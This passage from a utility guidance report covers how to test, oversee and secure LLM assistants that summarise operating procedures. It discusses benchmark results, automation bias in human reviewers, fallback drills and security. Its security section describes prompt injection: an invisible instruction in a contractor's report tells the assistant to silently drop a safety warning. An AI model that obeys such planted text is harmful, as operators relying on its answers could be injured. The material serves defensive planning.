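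In that system, GPT-4.1 used everything it had found so far to choose where to look next. Without this feature, the score fell to 43.5%, even though the model, documents and search tools were the same. A utility therefore learns little about a product's accuracy when the vendor names the model inside it.

The test also had a weakness that a utility should avoid in its own tests. Of the 65 questions that asked for a judgement, such as whether a design met a requirement, the correct answer was "yes" for 98%. An assistant that always said yes would have scored almost perfectly on them.

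*Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (Rossi, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an operator's work. The team used manuals from Fincantieri, an Italian shipbuilder, and three small models that a company can run on its own computer. They asked about 25 sets of symptoms in four ways each, using either the manual's own terms or vaguer ones, and either naming the right manual or not.

The researchers checked the best model's answers themselves. When the question used the right terms and named the manual, 8% of the answers were wrong. When the question used vague terms or didn't name the manual, 36% were wrong, and when it had both problems, more than half were wrong. A new technician working at night might well ask a vague question.

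Even the 8% figure underestimates material errors, because Rossi and colleagues called an answer wrong only if it was unrelated to the correct procedure. They counted answers with missing steps separately as "partial". Larger models would probably do better, but they still couldn't quote a passage that the software failed to retrieve. The software retrieved four passages per attempt, and the correct one was among them in only 41% of attempts that used the manual's terms and 19% of those that used vague ones.

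### Questions that the documents cannot answer

An assistant should sometimes answer that no procedure covers the situation. *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models do this, using 50 fault-finding flowcharts from a manufacturer and 1,676 simulated conversations. In half of the conversations, the operator reported a symptom that the flowchart did not cover or asked about something else. Each model's prompt contained the whole flowchart and an instruction to decline if nothing in it matched.

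When no step matched, the models invented one in only 2% to 9% of cases. But in 16% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, they chose a real step that did not apply. Checking that the step exists in the source would not catch this mistake. The operator might also trust the answer more because it cites a real step.

The models did better when the flowchart covered the operator's report, but they still named the correct next step only 70% to 85% of the time. Most of the ten models are now small or old, so their results are more useful as a reason to include unanswerable questions in tests than as an estimate of how a current assistant would perform.

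Rossi and colleagues also removed the correct procedures from their manuals and asked the same questions. Between 52% and 72% of the answers were then wrong, depending on the wording. In the rest, the assistant had sometimes worked out a useful procedure from similar ones, which the researchers found promising. For a utility, this is a concern because nobody has approved such a procedure, and the operator may not realise this.

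### What the water tests cover

The two published benchmarks closest to water utilities' work do not test operating procedures. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) covers the enforcement of environmental law. Its best score on municipal sewage was 62.13, from GPT-5.5 set to reason at length before answering, compared with 56.96 without that setting. On agricultural wastewater, GPT-5.5 scored lower with the longer reasoning (65.07) than without it (69.76). A utility therefore cannot assume that the setting that scores best on one subject is also best on another.

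*Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) tests small models on the abstracts of 100 research papers, with five larger LLMs as judges. All the papers appeared between March and June 2026, a sound precaution that makes it unlikely the models saw them in training. But understanding a research abstract is a different skill from keeping every caution in a chlorine procedure. A water utility will therefore have to produce its own evidence, and its internal procedures are good test material because a model has probably never seen them.

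### How an average hides a missing caution

Researchers often measure a summary or a retrieved answer by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = statements that the source supports ÷ all statements in the output

GPT-4.1 scored 0.93 in the test by Jeon and colleagues, so about one statement in 14 lacked support in the retrieved text. Experts interviewed for *RAGTrace* (2025) reported that models sometimes misread or ignore the passages they receive, so even good retrieval does not eliminate unsupported statements.

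Faithfulness also measures only what is in the output, so omissions do not lower it. Suppose a utility has 100 procedures, each with 19 steps and one caution. An assistant whose summaries copy every step correctly but leave out every caution would score 100% on faithfulness and keep 95% of the content.

A faithful answer can also be wrong. The assistant might correctly quote the limit for pump 1B when the operator asked about pump 2B. In the NuScale test, the faithfulness score and the LLM judges agreed on only 66.2% of the answers.

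Averages can also hide weak subjects. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model that runs on one workstation, on 14 past exams. The exams cover general reactor knowledge, not emergency procedures or the rules of a particular plant. Human candidates needed 80% on a single exam to pass, with no rounding up.

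Without extra training or retrieval, the model answered 51.9% of the 697 questions correctly and passed none of the exam papers. With both, it answered 79.8% correctly and passed eight papers. Its average on the seven papers for pressurised water reactors was 80.2%, just above the pass mark, but it failed four of them.

With the extra training and retrieval, the model answered 82.5% of text-only questions correctly, up from 47.2% originally. On questions with a diagram or other figure, its score fell from 71.3% to 68.4%. That fall could be chance, since there were only 136 such questions, but the average score rose by 28 points with no sign of improvement on figures. A utility whose procedures refer to drawings should score questions that include them separately.

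### Writing the test questions

Operators and technicians should write the questions, because they know what people ask and how they phrase it. The vendor should not see the questions before the test. Otherwise, it could adjust the product to them, and a good score would be weak evidence of how well the assistant answers other questions.

For a procedure assistant, the set should include:

- questions from past shifts, with their abbreviations, nicknames for equipment and spelling mistakes
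- the same question in precise and vague terms
- pairs of nearly identical pumps, lines or treatment streams
- procedures that the utility has recently revised
- yes-or-no questions for which the right answer is often "no"
- questions that no document answers, including symptoms that resemble those in a real procedure
- unusual conditions, such as a standby pump that is out for repair

The share of each type need not match daily use, because a test that matched it would include very few rare conditions. But the utility should report the results for each type separately and, if it calculates an overall error rate, weight each type by its share of daily use.

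For each question, an expert writes down in advance which steps, cautions and numbers the answer must contain. This prevents the marker from accepting an answer just because it is fluent. Some staff should also answer a sample of the questions without the assistant, so the utility can compare the two error rates.

### Marking the answers

Each answer needs several scores, and it should pass only if it has no material error under any of them:

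| Score | What the marker checks |
|---|---|
| Steps | Every required step is there |
| Cautions | Every caution, precondition, limit and hold point is there, next to the right step |
| Order | The steps are in the order of the controlled procedure |
| Numbers | Each value, unit and equipment tag matches the source exactly |
| Source support | The current revision, for the right plant unit, supports every statement |
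| Declining | The assistant says that the documents do not answer the question and names a person to contact |

Software can compare numbers, equipment tags and revision numbers with the source. LLMs can help score the rest, but only after the utility has compared their scores with people's. Rossi and colleagues had three LLMs score answers from 1 to 10. Each LLM's scores had a correlation of between 0.34 and 0.48 with the researchers' own, where 1 would be a perfect match. Combining the three raised the correlation to 0.69, which is still too weak to rely on when deciding whether a particular summary is safe.

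An LLM did better when Gil de Avalle and colleagues gave it the narrower task of deciding whether each answer declined, invented a step or chose a step that did not apply. Its agreement with people was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 between two people. LLMs therefore seem better at sorting answers into clear categories than at giving a general score for similarity.

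When a wrong answer could injure someone, two experts should mark each answer independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The utility can check the experts by mixing in summaries that are missing a caution, like the one for the hypochlorite pumps. If the experts don't notice the omission, their other marks are unreliable too.

### How many trials are enough

The formula given earlier for flawless scenarios has a simple approximation. After n independent trials without an error, the highest true error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is about:

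p = 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the true rate is below 0.1%, the utility needs about 3,000 trials without an error, ten times as many as for 1%. If an expert takes five minutes to mark each answer, marking all 3,000 takes 250 hours.

If the assistant makes a single error in n trials, the upper limit on its error rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the utility would need about 4,700 trials with only that one error to show a rate below 0.1%. After fixing the error, the utility needs new questions for a clean test, because the fix may work only for the questions already asked.

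The rule applies to each score separately. Suppose a test has 300 questions, but only 60 concern a procedure with a caution. If the answers include every caution, the utility has shown that the assistant omits cautions in less than 5% of such cases. Showing a rate below 1% would require 300 questions about procedures with cautions.

Testers learn more from asking a new question than from repeating an old one, because repeated runs of one scenario use the same documents and wording and so tend to succeed or fail together. The software that Rossi and colleagues tested never retrieved the correct passage for 5 of the 25 sets of symptoms, however often they repeated the question. Running the other 20 more times would not have revealed this failure.

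Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of trials:

effective trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of runs per scenario, and r is how closely runs of the same scenario resemble each other, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). Running 300 scenarios ten times each gives 3,000 answers. If r is 0.5, these are equivalent to about 545 independent trials, and a test without errors gives an upper limit of 0.55% on the error rate instead of 0.1%. If r is 1, they are equivalent to 300 trials. A test without errors gives no way to estimate r, so a cautious utility will count each scenario as one trial.

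Repeated runs are still necessary, because an assistant can answer well once and badly the next time. If it omits a caution in 10% of runs, the chance of catching the omission is 10% with one run, 41% with five and 88% with 20. Mylonas and colleagues ran each control-room task five times, which is a reasonable minimum. A scenario should pass only if every run passes.

### Testing in stages

Section 3.3 of the joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC recommends testing in stages. A utility starts with simple trials on test equipment, where it can make changes quickly. It then moves to more realistic systems that are still separate from live operations, including "hardware in the loop", which connects real equipment to a simulated process. It should move the AI into production for further testing only after sufficient testing on those systems. The agencies also advise utilities to avoid exposing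 live operational data in test systems.

For an assistant that summarises procedures, the stages could look like this:

1. On a separate computer, the assistant searches a small set of invented procedures, into which testers have put old revisions and misleading near-duplicates.
2. In the training simulator, it searches a copy of the real procedures while operators work through normal and emergency exercises.
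3. On real shifts, a few trained users try it on low-consequence work, and experts mark a large sample of its answers.

An assistant that only reads documents may not need hardware-in-the-loop testing, but one that prepares commands does. EPRI Journal similarly advises utilities to start with uses where errors are easy to detect and have limited impact. However, its examples include summarisation, and a caution missing from a summary is hard to detect. The four consequence grades are a better guide to which uses should come first.

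The agencies do not define what counts as enough testing, so the utility should write down the pass marks for each stage before it sees any results, when nobody yet has a reason to lower them.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of model, settings, standing instructions, index and documents. A change to any of them can alter the answers:

| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
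|---|---|---|
| A new model version or setting | The model drops cautions that the old one kept | The full test |
| New standing instructions | A request for shorter answers removes preconditions | The full test |
| A new index or search method | A caution ends up in a different passage from its step | The full test, with retrieval scored separately |
| A new procedure revision | The index still contains the old one | Questions on that procedure and similar ones, before staff use the revision |
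| New or renamed equipment | The search returns the procedure for a similar unit | Questions on both units |

A newer model can do worse than an older one on some tasks. In the *DiagFlowBench* cases where a model should have declined, Llama 3.3 chose an inapplicable step 15.7% of the time, while the two newer Llama 4 models did so 29.3% and 51.9% of the time.

Changes can also interact. Before extra training, the model Hwang and colleagues tested did better when the software split documents at their natural sections, but after training it did better with fixed-size passages. The difference was only about two percentage points each time, and some of it may be chance, but the reversal is a reason to test the new combination rather than rely on old results for its parts.

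A vendor that hosts the model could replace it without telling the utility. The contract should require notice of every change and let the utility keep the old version until the new one passes the utility's tests. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that vendors should tell customers if they discover signs that their AI can give improper advice. The utility can check for unannounced changes by comparing the version in its logs with the version it last tested. Some utilities will also have legal duties to control changes.

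The utility should repeat part of the test on a fixed schedule, even when no one has deliberately changed the system. The agencies warn of "model drift", in which accuracy falls because new data no longer resembles the data the model learned from. Although an LLM does not change by itself, its accuracy can fall as the plant, the documents and the questions change.

### What to log and when to stop

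When an answer is wrong, the utility must find out why. In the *RAGTrace* interviews, experts said they struggled to tell whether the search had missed the right passage or the model had misread it. The log should hold the question, the retrieved passages with their revision numbers, the standing instructions, the model version and settings, the answer and the time. Staff can then give the model the correct passage and repeat the question several times. If every answer is now right, the search was probably at fault.

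CISA and ASD's ACSC also want logs to identify the AI separately from human users and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator might not know whether a person or the assistant wrote a line in a shift report.

User complaints help reveal errors but are a poor measure of accuracy, because they include only the errors that somebody noticed. Each month, experts should grade a random sample of real answers, plus every answer from an emergency or other abnormal event. The utility should track the error rate for each score as well as the total.

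The same agencies advise utilities to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI. These should be specific enough that staff can apply them without debate when problems arise. If a utility accepts one material error in 200 answers and checks 100 random answers a month, it would expect an average of one error every two months. At that rate, three or more errors in one month would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time, so three should be enough to suspend the assistant.

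The utility should switch off a grade 3 use immediately after one missing caution or wrong limit, without waiting for statistics, because an uncaught error in such a use could injure people or cause a wide outage. It should then warn everyone who received a similar answer and check whether anyone acted on the error. It should allow the use again only after it has found the cause and the assistant has passed a test with new questions.

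The utility should also suspend the assistant if the monthly marking stops, for example because the experts are busy with an outage. Without the marking, the utility has no current evidence of the error rate, and a wrong answer is most likely to do harm during an outage. The utility can test the suspension rule with a drill in which managers announce an invented test failure, and observers record how long it takes to switch the assistant off and whether the shift can carry on with the controlled procedures alone.

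## Whether operators catch the assistant's errors

Even a well-tested assistant will sometimes be wrong, and under all three views, a person must then notice the error. The estimate of harmful events assumed that staff miss 30% of material errors. That figure was invented, and people in experiments have often missed far more.

### Automation bias in a flight simulator

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or to miss a problem because the automation did not report it. Psychologists call the resulting mistakes commission errors and omission errors. An operator who opens the wrong breaker on an assistant's advice makes a commission error. In 2003, FirstEnergy operators made omission errors when they took a lack of alarms to mean that all was well. Omission errors are harder to prevent because nothing on the screen prompts the operator to check.

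*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same job with and without an imperfect aid. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half the students, a computer also announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the computer could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

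Each student faced 100 events. The computer failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the average results:

| | With the computer aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six that the computer did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
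| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the total score, but students who had it gave about six fewer correct responses to the 12 events on which it failed, and 11 more to the other 88. If mistakes on those 12 events were twice as harmful as the others, the aid would do more harm than good, and a utility that looked only at the total score would miss this.

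The warning did not prevent the errors. Students guessed that about 82% of the computer's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, and still followed most of the wrong ones. An on-screen notice that an assistant can make mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough.

*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) attributes higher rates to Skitka's team, 55% for missed events and nearly 100% for wrong instructions followed, but they do not match the results for these students. Even 65% is more than double the 30% invented for the earlier example, and would raise the estimate there from 0.3 harmful events a year to 0.65.

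### Whether trained professionals do better

The students took part for course credit and had two five-minute practice runs. A licensed reactor operator or certified grid operator has far more training and knows that a mistake could hurt someone, so airline pilots are a closer comparison than the students.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Virtually all the pilots still shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

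Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. A utility should therefore not accept operators' own accounts as evidence that they checked. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A policy that "the operator remains responsible" therefore probably does little to prevent mistakes.

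Real danger does not reliably prevent automation bias either. In 2003, US Army Patriot air defence crews in the Iraq War shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", so the cause was partly organisational.

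Some evidence also suggests that experience helps. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) cites studies in which experienced decision-makers were less inclined to follow an algorithm, and others in which people quickly lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Anderson and colleagues describe grid operators as sceptical of new technology.

However, a sceptical operator is not necessarily good at spotting errors. An operator who rejects half the advice at random catches half the errors but loses half the good advice. A utility should therefore measure both the share of wrong advice that operators reject and the share of correct advice that they accept.

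The student experiments help show which safeguards are doubtful, but they cannot be used to estimate an error rate for licensed operators. The results with pilots suggest that training alone does not eliminate missed errors.

### Decision support in simulated control rooms

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz et al., 2025) tested decision support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. One group had an ordinary alarm display, and a second had alarms sorted by priority. A third had the sorted alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had everything the third had, plus an AI system (not an LLM) that detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and listed recovery steps.

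In two simpler scenarios, the group with AI support reacted and recovered faster than the third group. In the hardest scenario, where a flood of alarms arrived while the reactor was at risk of overheating, the AI system made no significant difference to the error rate. The analysis included only 21 people in each of these two groups, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the results don't support the expectation that advice helps most in an emergency.

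Sorting the alarms reduced errors in the hardest scenario, compared with the ordinary display. The researchers made about 30 comparisons between those two groups, so one or two could look significant by chance. The result is still a good reason for a utility to fix its alarm settings before buying an assistant to summarise alarms.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tracked people's eyes in the same simulator. During critical alarms, people with AI support concentrated more on its suggestions than on the procedure. Across the three scenarios, they reacted faster and reported a lower workload, but scored lower on situational awareness, their understanding of what was happening in the plant. (The abstract reports an increase in awareness, which the detailed results contradict.) In the simplest scenario of the larger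 study, the AI group also opened fewer procedures, which saves time but leaves operators with less information for noticing a mistake.

Abbas and colleagues also summarise an experiment on nuclear plants, in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%.

These experiments are good evidence that correct advice can help people with limited experience. But the formaldehyde experiments did not include deliberately wrong advice, so they cannot show how often participants would have caught it.

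### What changes when the output comes from an LLM

The aids in these experiments mostly gave alarms, short instructions or short lists of steps. LLM text is probably harder to check, because a false explanation can be as fluent as a true one, and a summary can omit a caution without contradicting anything on the screen. In the flight simulator, a wrong instruction visibly conflicted with a gauge.

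Operators find it harder to learn where the assistant goes wrong if its answers vary. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, people running a simulated pasteurising plant (which has something in common with a water treatment plant) could learn to trust an unreliable system if it behaved consistently, according to *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017). An operator can allow for a gauge that always reads 5% high much more easily than for an assistant that includes a caution in the morning and omits it in the afternoon.

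*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* cites reviews of AI systems that were 80% to 90% accurate, in which users who followed wrong advice were 26% more likely to make an incorrect decision. This supports the general concern but does not measure the share of errors that people catch. The best test of an approval gate for a grid assistant does not measure it either, because a script gave all the approvals. Evidence from students and office workers cannot show what share operators would catch, because students and office workers rarely have to check text while alarms are sounding.

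A utility will therefore have to measure its own staff's detection rate, which it can do by planting errors. Suppose 20 operators each review 30 summaries in the training simulator, and one summary in 20 contains a material error. That makes 600 reviews with 30 errors. At three minutes per review, the exercise takes each operator an hour and a half. If they catch 21 of the 30 errors, the measured detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 51% and 85%. If they catch all 30, the utility has shown with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 10%.

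The errors should be as varied as those in the hypochlorite example, and the utility should report omissions separately. Most of the summaries should be correct, because if half were wrong, operators would expect errors and check more carefully than they do at work. Even one wrong summary in 20 is more than a good assistant should produce, so operators may catch a smaller share of errors on a normal shift than in the test.

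### When advice should appear

Experienced operators seldom compare a long list of options. Anderson and colleagues use Klein's research on decisions under pressure to explain how grid operators work. The operator picks up cues from alarms and displays and recognises a pattern from earlier events. The pattern suggests one course of action, which the operator tests by imagining the result or running a simulation. The operator acts if the result looks good enough and otherwise tries another option.

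Early advice could interfere with the recognition step. If a diagnosis appears with the first alarm, the operator may look for cues that fit it instead of working out what happened. The assistant's suggestion could also replace the operator's own first option, and an operator who finds it good enough may not think of another.

When there is time, the software should show the measurements first, let the operator record a likely cause, and only then show the assistant's advice. A disagreement between the operator's diagnosis and the advice is a warning that one of them is wrong. At a waterworks with full storage tanks, the delay does almost no harm. On a grid, operators may have 15 minutes to correct a serious violation, so they can usually spend 30 seconds on a first diagnosis.

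An operator who has only a minute to act may not have time to form a view and then compare it with the assistant's advice. In that case, the utility should rely on automatic protection and rehearsed emergency procedures, and limit the assistant to facts that the operator can verify at a glance. For example, Anderson and colleagues suggest checking that the power flowing into a busbar, the conductor that joins several lines at a substation, equals the power flowing out. If the assistant shows both numbers, the operator can check this in seconds.

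Errors are harder to catch in unusual conditions. Operators generally know that switching in a capacitor will raise the local voltage, but estimating by how much can be very difficult when the grid is in an unfamiliar state. In that case, a calculation from a separate simulator would be more useful than having the LLM check its own advice.

### Four ways to arrange the check

The phrase "human in the loop" covers arrangements that ask very different things of the person:

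| Arrangement | What the person must do | Added work |
|---|---|---|
| Source beside the summary | Compare the two, including anything the summary may have left out | Almost as much time as reading the source alone |
| Own judgement first | Diagnose the problem before seeing the advice | From a few seconds for a choice from a list to several minutes for a full diagnosis |
| Second checker | Repeat the check without relying on the first person's conclusion | A second person's time, and possibly a delay |
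| Click to approve | Decide whether a finished draft is right | A few seconds, or much longer if the person really checks it |

Skitka's report has some evidence for showing the source beside the answer. In one of three written exercises, 61 students each played a nuclear shift supervisor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. They saw both claims together, with a stated reliability for each, and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked at them and trusted the computer more.

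Displaying the source should therefore work better than linking to it. But the students compared two short statements without time pressure, which is much easier than comparing a summary with a 12-page procedure. To catch omissions, the reader has to start from the procedure and check that each step, caution and limit appears in the summary.

The students in the same exercise also showed a bias toward whichever source recommended action, especially when failing to act could release radioactivity. An operator may therefore be too quick to accept advice to act when the instrument readings support waiting. The assistant should show, beside each recommendation, the predicted result of doing nothing.

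The case for having operators make a judgement before they see the assistant's advice rests on how operators think, not on a trial with them. A utility could test it by planting the same errors in the advice for all shifts, then giving half of them the advice immediately and the other half only after they record a diagnosis. It should also measure response times, because catching more errors is no improvement if operators miss a 15-minute limit.

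A second checker helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. If each person misses a share p of the errors, the share that both miss is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between the two people's misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they miss the same errors). If each person misses 30% of errors, both miss 9% of them when r is 0, about 20% when r is 0.5 and 30% when r is 1. Two people who read the same summary are likely to overlook the same missing caution.

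Skitka tested whether a second person reduces errors, using 144 students in crews, half with one person and half with two. The second person made no significant difference to either type of error. The second person also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a colleague in a control room has other work. A utility should therefore give the second checker the original work order and the controlled procedure, and show them the assistant's draft only after they have written down the critical steps.

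Asking the operator to click to approve adds the least work but is the weakest safeguard. It resembles the flight simulator task, in which people saw an instruction and pressed a button. In the experiment with crews, half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and it made no difference. A box labelled "I have checked this" would probably do no better. Asking the operator to type the equipment number from the original work order is more promising because it forces them to look at another document.

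Training had a limited effect in that experiment. Students who learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Telling people that they must verify every instruction, without explaining the bias, did not clearly help. Neither kind of training reduced the number of events they missed. Training on automation bias is worth giving, but the students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

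### The conditions for a meaningful check

A human check can work only if the reviewer has enough time, the competence to recognise an error, information that does not come from the assistant, and the authority to refuse. If any of these is missing, the utility should not count the reviewer as a barrier when it estimates the risk of harmful events. Some AI laws will require human oversight, but naming a reviewer who does not meet these conditions adds little protection.

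| Condition | What the utility should require | What would show that it is met |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A minimum checking time for each use, and no use of the assistant where the situation allows less | Logs show how long operators spend on each draft, and supervisors follow up approvals that took only a few seconds |
| Competence | Only people who can do the task without the assistant may check its output | Each checker passes a test that includes planted errors and correct advice |
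| Independent information | The checker can see an instrument, the controlled procedure or the full alarm list | Testers give the assistant a false reading, and operators find the true one elsewhere |
| Authority | Operators can refuse advice without a manager's consent, and no target rewards acceptance | Records show refusals, and reviews find that nobody suffered for a reasonable one |

Operators' formal authority to reject the assistant's advice is easily undermined, because an operator may have to explain the delay after rejecting good advice but can blame the software after following bad advice. Managers should review a sample of accepted recommendations as carefully as they review refusals.

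The utility can also use the log to detect that operators aren't checking drafts. Suppose tests show that 1% of drafts contain a material error, but operators have approved 500 in a row. The chance that all 500 were free of material errors is about 0.7%, so the operators have almost certainly approved at least one error, and the utility should look for it.

### Keeping the skill to work without the assistant

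Operators can lose skills as they use the assistant. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work, so people get less practice but still have to step in when it fails.

*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* describes a more recent example, from the Wharton business school. Students who used generative AI did better during practice, but in exams without it they scored 17% worse than students who had never used it. The students were learning something new, so the experiment is more relevant to trainees than to operators with 20 years' experience. Trainees should therefore learn to diagnose faults and use the controlled procedures before they get access to the assistant.

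Section 1.3 of the joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC warns that staff may lose manual skills, misinterpret AI output, or be unable to troubleshoot an AI system that malfunctions. The agencies recommend teaching staff how AI works and what to do when its output is invalid, and setting clear operating procedures for tasks that involve AI. They also encourage operators to ask for documentation of how a system reached its output. For an LLM, that documentation should consist of the sources and measurements it used, because the LLM's explanation of its own reasoning may also be false.

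Under Section 4.2, an AI system should fail without disrupting critical operations, and utilities should update their existing safety and incident response procedures to cover its possible failures and how to bypass or replace it. For an assistant, the procedures should state who may switch it off, where staff can find the controlled documents and full alarm list, and what happens to drafts still waiting for approval.

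A utility can find out whether this works only by practising it. The drills should cover at least three different failures:

- The assistant stops responding during an alarm flood, and the shift continues with the ordinary displays.
- It keeps working but gives plausible wrong advice, and operators have to notice before they can fall back.
- A manager suspends it after a failed test, and staff have to find and recheck work that relied on its earlier answers.

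A drill that switches the assistant off tests only the easiest case, because everyone can see that it has failed. Drills in which the assistant gives wrong advice belong in the simulator, where a missed error cannot harm anyone. At a waterworks, these drills should include the technician who works alone at night, using the phone and documents that person would have on shift.

The utility should run the same exercises before it introduces the assistant and record how long operators take and how many errors they make. Without this baseline, it cannot tell later whether skills have declined. It could repeat the exercises every six months, and more often for rare tasks. Between exercises, operators can work some ordinary shifts without the assistant to stay in practice.

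If a shift's drill results fall clearly below its first results, the utility should restrict the assistant to document search for that shift until its members have retrained and passed the drill. The restriction also gives them more practice in the work the assistant had taken over.

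## Securing the assistant and the data it reads

The tests and checks described so far are meant for accidental errors. An attacker could cause errors on purpose, or use the assistant to learn how the utility's equipment works. Either attack can start on the office network, where most assistants run, without access to OT.

### What an attacker could use

Section 2.2 of CISA's joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), lists two types of data that utilities should protect first. The first is engineering configuration data, which includes network diagrams, equipment inventories, descriptions of operating sequences, and logic diagrams that show when a controller will start, stop or trip equipment. This data stays useful to an attacker for years because a substation's layout rarely changes. The second is measurements such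 as voltages, pressures and flows. These go out of date quickly, but they can reveal patterns of activity, and a model trained on them may retain traces long after the measurements are out of date.

NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of the harm. An attacker tricks a lead engineer with a targeted email and steals grid diagrams and modelling data. Months later, gunmen attack the equipment that the stolen data shows to be critical.

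A procedure assistant collects much of this material in one index, which usually contains the text of every passage as well as its vector. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that centralised operational data can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack. Someone with a stolen password could also ask the assistant questions in plain English instead of reading thousands of files. The assistant's logs need the same protection as the index, because they include passages from it.

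The model and its updates need protection because anyone who alters them can affect every answer. A connection to OT could let an attacker who controls the assistant reach the equipment.

### Altered documents, prompt injection and leaks

An attacker can make an assistant give wrong answers by editing the documents it reads, without changing the model. Suppose someone with editing rights to a shared folder raises the maximum bearing temperature in a pump manual from 80°C to 110°C. The assistant would then quote 110°C and link to the manual. Its answer would score perfectly on faithfulness, and an operator who checked the source would find the same wrong number. Comparing the answer with the controlled copy would reveal the change only if the attacker had edited a different copy. A careless employee could cause the same problem by saving a draft in the wrong folder.

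In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the model reads so that the model will follow them. This works because the model receives everything as one text and cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. For example, a contractor's report might contain an instruction, invisible on the printed page, to leave out a particular warning. An engineer who asks the assistant an ordinary question would then see an answer that looks normal but lacks the warning.

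The damage an injected instruction can cause depends on what the assistant can do. If the assistant can only search and write text, the instruction can mislead the reader or reveal other documents. If it can also send messages or prepare commands, the instruction could trigger those actions too. CISA and ASD's ACSC name prompt injection as a risk but give no detailed advice on it.

Filters that look for suspicious text help, but an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99% of injected passages, and an attacker gets 100 different versions into the documents. If the filter's chance of missing each one is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

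1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for accidental errors, but it is too high to protect well against an attacker who can easily retry. A utility should therefore assume that some injected text will reach the model, and limit what the model can do with it.

Data can leak without an attacker. An employee who pastes a logic diagram into a public chatbot has sent it to an outside company, which may store it or train a model on it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models in an environment that an outside party hosts or controls. They add that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's directions, even against its customer's interests. Data can also leak inside the utility if the assistant answers a contractor's question from documents the contractor has no right to open.

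### What NERC's ranking of AI risks can show

In July 2025, NERC asked the North American power industry to rank security risks to the grid, to help prepare a roadmap of changes to NERC's security standards. The targeting of AI tools ranked 18th of the 21 risks listed in *CIP Roadmap*, a NERC slide presentation (Buchanan, 2026), and theft of sensitive grid information ranked 19th. Supply chain attacks ranked first, insider threats third, phishing fourth and cloud compromise eighth.

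The AI risk's low rank in NERC's survey does not show that AI assistants are safe. NERC defined the risk as the poisoning of training data and gave the example of an automatic voltage system that destabilises the grid. That definition does not cover prompt injection into a document assistant. Respondents also ranked each risk by its likelihood and its effect on the reliability of the whole grid, so a technology that few control rooms use will rank low even if it is dangerous for those that use it.

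The ranking also splits the threats to an assistant across several entries. A malicious model update is a supply chain attack, an employee who alters a manual is an insider threat, and a leak from a vendor's storage may be a cloud compromise. All three entries ranked well above AI.

The survey also has practical limits. Buchanan reports that 43 of the 88 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks. People who are tired of a long list probably rank its lower half less carefully, so the difference between 18th and, say, 14th means little. However, the original list had 34 risks (NERC, 2026), and NERC dropped about a dozen, generally because they were clearly less serious. AI targeting therefore ranks low among the remaining risks, but not near the bottom of the original list.

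NERC also scored the risks itself and says the scores are better read as high, medium or low than as precise rankings. One of its criteria gives the lowest score to risks without a known precedent. This is sensible for setting priorities today but tends to understate new threats.

The ranking is most useful for deciding what to fix first. A utility with a small security team should deal with stolen passwords and unsafe vendor updates before buying a specialised filter for prompt injection, because those weaknesses threaten everything on the network, including the assistant.

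### Following one question through a one-way design

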